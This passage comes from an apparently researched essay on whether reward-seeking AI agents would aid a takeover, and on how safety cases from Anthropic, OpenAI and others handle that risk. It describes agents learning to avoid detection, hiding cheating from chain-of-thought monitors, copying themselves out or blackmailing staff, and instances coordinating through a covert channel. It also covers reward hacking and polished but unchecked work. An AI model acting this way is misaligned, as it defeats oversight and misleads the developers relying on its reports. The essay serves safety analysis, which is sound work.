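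Developers could also change the agent's motive while trying to correct it. An on-episode reward-seeker is comparatively easy to catch because it games its tasks and may accept an honest test. A company that finds these signs will probably discard the model or retrain it until they disappear.

If a test offers a model reward that would get it replaced, the model could pass by declining because it wants what its developers want. An influence-seeker would also pass, because it wants to be the system that people keep and use. Redwood Research thinks a reward-seeker could easily turn into an influence-seeker. Throughout training, getting high reward also kept the agent's way of thinking in place. When a test first makes it choose between getting reward and preserving its way of thinking, declining the reward might seem to the agent like the natural continuation of what it was doing.

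Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer trains 100 candidate models and discards any that accept an honest test. On-episode reward-seekers accept 80% of the time, influence-seekers and schemers accept 10% of the time, and models that want what the developer wants never accept.

| Candidates left | On-episode reward-seekers | Influence-seekers and schemers | Models that want what the developer wants |
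|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 80 (80%) | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| After one test | 16 (46%) | 9 (26%) | 10 (29%) |
| After two tests | 3.2 (15%) | 8.1 (38%) | 10 (47%) |

The tests make the developer much more likely to end up with a good model, but they also nearly quadruple the chance of getting one that hides its aims. The takeover argument applied to 80% of the candidates at the start but applies to only 15% of those that pass both tests. A developer who then argued that any remaining misalignment was probably short-sighted reward-seeking would be relying on figures from before the tests.

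Retraining a model that fails its tests is riskier than discarding it, because the model may only learn to hide its misalignment. According to Redwood Research, a company whose training keeps producing misaligned models can release a model it knows is misaligned, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind its competitors. Keeping the tests out of training doesn't fully solve the problem, since developers will still favour whichever changes to the training process improve test results.

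An influence-seeker isn't a schemer at first, because it cares only about its influence over the period for which developers are selecting models, perhaps a single release. But Redwood Research expects this limit to gradually disappear. Once the model is in steady use, it can't gain much more influence in the short run, so even a slight concern for the more distant future may start to guide its choices, and complete power would remove the risk of being replaced.

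### Learning not to get caught

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent visibly does or on the state of the world, as almost all current ones do. With such a function, punishing lying is the same as punishing getting caught lying, so Byrnes argues that the agent will learn to avoid getting caught.

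Suppose an agent that breaks a rule gains 0.1 reward if nobody notices and loses 1 if somebody does, and that developers notice half of all violations. Always breaking the rule averages 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.45, so training discourages it. But if the agent can recognise situations where developers notice only 5% of violations, breaking the rule there averages 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1 = +0.045, so an agent that breaks it only in those situations outscores one that never does.

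Byrnes thinks adding traps doesn't change this, because an agent that falls for one learns to recognise traps. Similarly, someone who buys a bad scone learns only that this scone was bad. A prisoner whom guards have repeatedly caught and punished for trying to escape still wants to leave, and will walk out if a riot leaves the gate open.

An on-episode reward-seeker already cheats when it expects to get away with it until its score is final. Byrnes also expects the agent to want to secretly copy itself onto the internet so that the copy can gather money and power. A powerful ally outside the laboratory would help with almost anything a reward function might measure, and could even blackmail staff into awarding the maximum score.

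One commenter replied that training rewards an agent only for what its actions achieve within some time limit T, so it should seek power secretly only if that pays off within T, which is currently short. This is close to Carlsmith's reasoning about episodes. Byrnes answered that people's plans have no such limit. For example, a 10-year-old can have a 30-year career plan, which is longer than the child has been alive. Another commenter expected T itself to grow, perhaps to a year or ten years, as companers train models on longer work.

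The child's career plan shows that learning from short-term rewards can produce long-term aims. This bears on how often training would produce an agent that cares only about its current episode and keep it that way, but it doesn't show that such an agent would want a takeover. Byrnes's confident claims are about a kind of system nobody has built, which would learn by methods like those of the human brain. Byrnes is more cautious about language models, saying only that much heavier reinforcement learning could plausibly produce the same result.

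### A penalty that Google applied by mistake

In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly covered a model's written reasoning during training, so the training punished visible signs of cheating (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate the effect of such a penalty, Google analysed an existing small training run that wasn't part of any production model.

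Over that run, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. In a similar run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

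OpenAI had found the same danger in 2025. *CoT Monitoring* reports that a monitor model that reads an AI's written reasoning detects cheating much better than one that sees only its actions. It also reports that adding this monitor to the reward helps when the training pressure is light. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that under stronger pressure, models learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

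Google's result is good evidence that penalizing what developers can see may remove the signs of cheating without stopping the cheating. It is much weaker evidence that the model's motive changed. The penalty lowered the score of the current episode, so an on-episode reward-seeker would also have stopped mentioning shortcuts. So would a model with no particular aim, if training had made certain words less likely. The published figures give no evidence that the model cared about staying in use or gaining power later.

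The accident makes it harder to check whether a motive has lasted, because a model's written reasoning is one of the few places where a new long-term aim might show. The accident is also a reason to doubt one of Redwood Research's suggestions for keeping agents from acting on outsiders' offers, which is to train against any reasoning about such offers. Redwood Research's alternative is to reject that reasoning when it appears in use, instead of training against it. This puts no direct pressure on the model to hide the reasoning, provided the developers don't later train on the rejected cases.

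## How much weight safety cases can place on the argument

A developer has to decide whether to use the repair agent before anyone knows whether its motive will stay the same. One way to justify the decision is a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

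A safety claim needs to specify its context. A developer could defend the claim that the repair agent, working for six months on one company's code under stated monitoring, will not help to cause a catastrophe, but "the repair agent is safe" is too vague to defend. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to training as well, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, not only to deploy.

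### Inability, containment and trust

*Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument a developer can make for an AI system's safety. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause the harm, that the measures around it would stop it, or that it is trustworthy and would not cause the harm even though it could. For very capable systems, the developer can also defer to AI advisers whose judgement it has good reason to trust.

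An inability argument for the repair agent might be based on its failure at every test of the skills needed to break into a data centre. A containment argument might be based on the fact that it works offline and a second system reads every change it makes. A trust argument needs evidence about what the agent wants, which is harder to get because an agent with bad motives may behave well on purpose.

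Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) combines several of these with system-level measures such as monitoring and access control, which can limit harm even if the model's motives turn out to be bad. It also outlines how developers could build safety cases from the combination.

A developer who relies on the argument from short episodes trusts the agent only not to help a takeover, and accepts from the start that it may lie, cheat and do poor work whenever that earns reward. This is an unusual trust argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a more typical one, in which the developer trains an agent to be honest by having AI systems argue against each other. The developer then has to show that the agent debates well, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the agent will not become much less honest during deployment,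 and that the setting can tolerate some errors.

The two approaches also conflict in practice. The debate proposal uses online training to keep the agent honest after release, but online training can lengthen a reward-seeker's episode unless the developer cuts off credit at the end of each job.

### A safety case for the repair agent

Suppose tests suggest that the repair agent seeks reward, and the company still wants to use it for six months to improve its monitoring software. To argue that the agent will not plant weaknesses that help a later takeover, the company needs evidence for each of the six premises.

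| Premise | Evidence the company would need | Can anyone supply it in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent values only current-episode reward | Tests that change its beliefs about the grader, honest tests that it accepts, and a way to detect a slight wish for long-term power | In part, but a very slight wish could escape all of these tests |
| The episode ends before a takeover could pay | The longest gap between an action and the last update that depends on it, and the shortest time a takeover could take | The company can find the first; the second is a forecast |
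| The agent cannot gain by seizing the reward process in time | Attempts by skilled attackers to reach the grader, and a record of how fast the company corrects scores | In part, mainly for agents that work offline |
| The agent does not care about copies or later episodes | Choices in which it can give up reward to raise a copy's score | Hardly; Woodruff and Mallen's estimate for a reward-seeker is 55% |
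| Nobody can pay it to help a takeover | Staged bribes, and secure storage of scores | Only for small, staged offers |
| Its motive stays as it is | Repeated audits, and control over what instances can pass to one another | In part, but one unnoticed instance might be enough |

The company has most influence over the second premise, because it writes the code that assigns reward. It can also give agents smaller jobs, in which seizing control is a less promising route to reward. Redwood Research compares an agent whose task is to advance the frontier of AI capabilities with many agents that each improve one part of training on a small share of the budget. Agents with smaller jobs cooperate less well towards the overall goal, though, much as bureaucracy slows a large organisation.

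For the third premise, the company has to show that it can act before the score is final. An incident at OpenAI gives a rough idea of the speeds involved. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), an agent training on a search task on 20 September exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. An agent with a one-hour episode could have had its score by then. OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so most of the remaining delay would come from deciding to give the order.

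The same news report is relevant to the fourth premise. In the July breach of outside systems that led OpenAI to tighten its controls, agents the company had meant to keep apart used an internal service for managing software packages as a message board. Instances can evidently coordinate when they have a channel. That doesn't show that any of them valued another's reward, since a message might have helped each agent with its own task. But a company that relies on its agents' selfishness to prevent cooperation would have to explain why they cooperated here.

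Redwood Research proposes an experiment that would provide evidence about the sixth premise. Tests of AI control usually assume worst-case behavior, so a team of human attackers chooses everything the untrusted model does. In the proposed version, the attackers control only a small and perhaps random share of the model's actions, and must cause a safety failure elsewhere, for example by spreading a harmful aim to other instances. If they kept failing, this would be some evidence that one corrupted instance could not corrupt the rest.

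The argument's conclusion is weak because it depends on six uncertain premises. Suppose, for illustration, that the company is 90% sure of each premise, given that the earlier ones hold. It can then be only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, sure of all six. To be 99% sure of all six, it would need to be about 99.8% sure of each. The 55% estimate for the fourth premise would limit the total to at most 55%, however good the evidence for the others was.

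This doesn't mean that the agent would attempt sabotage in the remaining cases. It means that the company could no longer rule out a motive for it. The effect on the overall risk depends on what else could go wrong, which the company can write as

risk = Σₘ P(m) × P(attempt | m) × P(success | attempt)

where m runs over the motives the model might have. Suppose that before testing the company gives a 5% chance to a schemer, 20% to some kind of reward-seeker and 75% to a model that would never attempt sabotage. If it cautiously assumes that every schemer and every reward-seeker would try, the chance of an attempt is 25%. If 55% of reward-seekers want only current-episode reward and the other premises hold for them, it falls to 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.45, or 14%. Even if every reward-seeker were of the safe kind, the 5% from schemers would remain.

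Safeguards that stopped 99 attempts in 100 would cut the risk to a hundredth, whatever the model's motive. On these figures, the argument about episodes rules out less than half of the risk, and none of the part that comes from schemers. A company could reasonably use it as extra support for a safety case that containment already justifies, but not to justify weaker containment.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI rely on

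In October 2025, Anthropic published its first safety case about misalignment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the team defended a few dozen small claims about the model and its monitoring instead of three big ones, then wrote a couple of pages on how they fitted together for each of nine routes to disaster.

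Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* covers Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. In it, Anthropic claims that models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous and consistent goals, and that an assessment of Opus 4.6 found no sign of any. Anthropic also claims that the model could not have hidden such goals, since it completed a secret side task under monitoring only 18% of the time, even when told to try, and that it is too limited in reasoning without a written trace to carry out complex harmful plans. Anthropic considered none of these four claims sufficient alone.

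Anthropic made a supporting point close to the argument about episodes when it wrote that it did not train on the extremely long or real-world tasks that might encourage a model to seek power. It had no exact definition of a narrow task, so it gave Claude Opus 4.5 details of each training environment and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely the environment was to encourage power-seeking or attempts to change the wider world. None of the rated environments scored above 18, though the rating failed to run for a few others.

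Anthropic used this to argue that training was unlikely to create a power-seeking model, not that a model which already wants reward would have no use for later power. The ratings also covered instructions and scoring rules but not the longest delay between an action and an update that depends on it, which a safety case based on short episodes would need.

By August 2026 the rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month makes eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misalignment does little expected harm, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the remaining misalignment.

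METR has reviewed several of these documents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not have inspected the training code to check the length of an episode, even if Anthropic had relied on that length. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

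METR has disagreed with Anthropic on another subject, how far AI could speed up research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

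OpenAI set out its first guidelines in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would like these to be full safety cases, but treats that as an aspiration because new abilities emerge at each level and make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor.

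In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's development and use into three stages: research, use by employees and public release. As 日本時事新聞 reports, a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI uses four protections: the model's own alignment, restrictions on what it can reach, filters that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. During research the company relies mainly on restrictions and monitoring, because it thinks nobody can yet count on alignment alone. Once employees use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code, so evidence about the model's motives matters much more then.

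None of these documents lists the limited horizon of reward-seekers among the claims its safety argument depends on. Companies have good reason to leave it out, because a company with strong evidence that a model wanted only its score would do better to retrain the model than to publish an argument for trusting it. The limited-horizon argument could still help a company predict which harms to expect if its model turned out to be a reward-seeker. Anthropic's February report names eight ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe, and the argument affects them very differently.

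| Route in Anthropic's February report | If all six premises hold for a reward-seeker |
|---|---|
| Poor work spread across safety research | Still likely wherever nobody checks the work |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | No motive, unless the sabotage raises the current score |
| Hidden weaknesses in code, or corrupted training data, to help later models | No motive, because the benefit comes after the episode |
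| Escaping the company's computers, or running unmonitored copies inside them | No lasting motive, but it might do either briefly to raise its score |
| Sabotage at other AI companies or in governments | No motive, unless the task itself rewards it |

A company that found signs of reward-seeking could use a comparison like this to move people from searching for hidden weaknesses to checking the quality of ordinary research. This would be risky, because a schemer can produce the same signs.

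Alex Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, thinks Anthropic's reports should focus on fitness-seeking. Among other changes, Mallen wants tests in which good behaviour costs the model success at its task, since a model that seeks only good scores will behave well when that also brings success. Anthropic attributed most of the faults it saw in Opus 4.6 to a simple goal of completing assigned tasks, but a model that wanted the score for completing them would have looked much the same.

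Mallen also objects to treating a model's motives at release as a guide to its later motives. Anthropic's pilot report didn't discuss how misalignment might spread between instances after release. A later report, on Mythos and Opus 4.7, did, and Mallen calls the discussion reasonable but wants it to influence the overall assessment more. Mallen grants that there is a case for the simpler approach with current models, since there is little reason to expect the dangerous motive later if a thorough and realistic audit finds nothing resembling it. But the motive may need to arise only once in millions of jobs, and an audit samples far fewer.

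### Work that only has to look good

Most safety research is hard to check, and an agent that cares only about its score has no reason to do the parts that nobody will check. Suppose the company asks the repair agent to test a new model for dangerous faults and write a report. The agent could spend two hours looking for kinds of fault that the instructions don't mention, or spend them polishing the report, which would raise its expected score by 0.03. If it misses such a fault, the grader notices 5% of the time and takes off 0.40. Even a search that was sure to find a fault would save the agent only 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, so the agent polishes the report. It would search only if the grader noticed more than 7.5% of missed faults.

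The company then reads a report that no fault was found. Suppose one model in five has such a fault and a proper search would find it 80% of the time. After a proper search that found nothing, the chance of a fault would be 0.04/0.84, or about 5%. After this agent's report it is still 20%, and the company doesn't know whether the report came from a proper search.

Redwood Research worries about such Potemkin work, which looks better than it is, partly because a company that has handed its safety research and strategy to these agents may enter a period of very rapid progress with plans that only look sound. Or the company may realise that it can't tell whether its plans are sound.

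Reward-seeking could also weaken safety cases because AI systems already produce some of the evidence. In February, Anthropic relied on Claude models to rate training environments and to grade, monitor and score other Claude models. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from the most important settings and saw few serious misses, but they read only a handful for one sabotage test. The August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A reviewer seeking a good score would raise objections its graders would recognise, and might not look for others.

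Sloppiness does less harm to research that makes AI more capable, because an agent that proposes a faster training method can run it and measure whether it works. Redwood Research therefore expects sloppy AI work to hold back safety more than capability, so by the time AI systems have greatly accelerated AI development, their safety research may lag far behind. It also raises the counterargument that if safety will come mostly from slowing down while humans do the necessary work, sloppy early systems might provide useful extra time, provided that they didn't also make people's judgement much worse.

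Poor work doesn't prove that an agent seeks reward. Redwood Research notes that a well-meaning agent might lack good habits for tasks on which it has had little useful feedback. Developers can respond to both problems in a similar way, by improving how they check the agent's work, especially late in training and on safety research. A reward-seeker should adapt quickly to better checking, because it already knows how to pursue a high score and needs only to learn what now earns one.

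If the agent trusts its instructions about scoring, the company might not need to retrain it. In the example, the company could announce that experts would look for missed faults closely enough to catch 10% of them. That would make the search worth 0.04 to the agent, more than the 0.03 it gets from polishing. The announcement has to be true, for the same reason that promises of reward do.

Some research can't be judged for a year. For that, Redwood Research suggests a chain of forecasts, each of which the developer scores against the next. If Q is the quality that finally becomes apparent, the chain is

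F₁ = E[F₂], F₂ = E[F₃], …, Fₙ = E[Q]

The agent's reward is F₁, which it receives within its own short episode. If every forecast is unbiased, F₁ equals Q on average, so the agent has a reason to do research that will hold up. This depends on honest scoring at every step. Redwood Research warns that gaming a long-term measure could do more damage than gaming an ordinary one, and it would not make such measures the main incentive.

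Monitoring other copies may be an exception, since reward-seekers, unlike schemers, have no shared long-term plan to protect.

### A reward motive built on purpose

Developers who expect imperfect grading to produce some reward-seeking could try to choose which kind they get. Woodruff and Mallen propose that developers give the model a "spillway motivation", named after the channel that carries flood water safely past a dam. This is a limited desire for reward that can account for any cheating the model learns and is designed to do as little harm as possible.

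The method relies on how reinforcement learning assigns credit. When a model cheats and scores well, the update strengthens whatever led it to cheat, and the misbehaviour can spread to other situations, as it did in the Anthropic experiment described earlier. Before reinforcement learning begins, the developer would train the model on documents that describe the harmless motive, so that the model readily thinks of that motive when it has a chance to cheat. The update should then strengthen the thought "this task gives points for passing the tests, and I want the points" rather than a general willingness to do harm.

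Redwood Research lists four properties the motive should have, which closely match premises of the takeover argument. The motive should be easy to satisfy, so that a developer can award a high score in advance and leave the agent little to gain from seizing the grader. The agent should believe what developers tell it about reward, because otherwise neither the advance award nor an honest test will work. The same trust might let developers tell it when its episode ends. The motive should be stable, so that it doesn't become a long-term ambition when the agent reflects on it. The agent should also respond only to incentives from its developers, so that outsiders can't win its help with a takeover by promising reward.

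The list does not include indifference to copies, so a model that met all four conditions could still want high scores for every instance of its weights. That might do no harm while developers stayed in control and kept their promises, but to satisfy the argument's fourth premise, they would have to separately instil in the model a concern for only its own instance's score.

An agent that trusts developers' statements about reward in its instructions can also be misled by anyone else who manages to write there. Redwood Research has suggested designating a specially trusted part of the prompt. This limits the problem to that part, which the developer then has to protect as carefully as the grader.

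An alternative is inoculation prompting, which Anthropic used in its highest-risk training settings for Opus 4.6. The developer tells the model during training that it may exploit the scoring, so a model that does so is still following instructions. If this works, the model need not come to want reward at all. But Redwood Research points out that it makes the model very familiar with the idea of protecting its real motives through training, which is what schemers do. A spillway motivation is less ambitious, since it accepts a flawed motive in the hope of avoiding a worse one.

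The proposal would strengthen the first premise of the repair agent's safety case, since the company would know which motive it had tried to instil. The company would still have to show that training had produced that motive rather than another that earns the same scores. Redwood Research wants experiments on whether training produces the intended motive, and would also use such models to test whether agents can be satisfied with few resources and whether they resist manipulation. It suggests devoting about 10% of the work on fitness-seeking to making the motive safer and about 30% to preventing it.

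Redwood Research also describes ways the plan could backfire. Talk of exploiting graders might lead the model to try it more often. Skills the model learned while pursuing points might depend on that pursuit, so that the agent would perform worse once it had been given a high score. And a model with a clear and consistent desire for reward could be better at finding unfamiliar ways to get it, including ways that undermine human control. In the earlier rule for when seizing control is worthwhile, awarding a high score raises a, the amount the agent expects from cooperating, but greater skill at pursuing reward raises q, its chance of succeeding by force.
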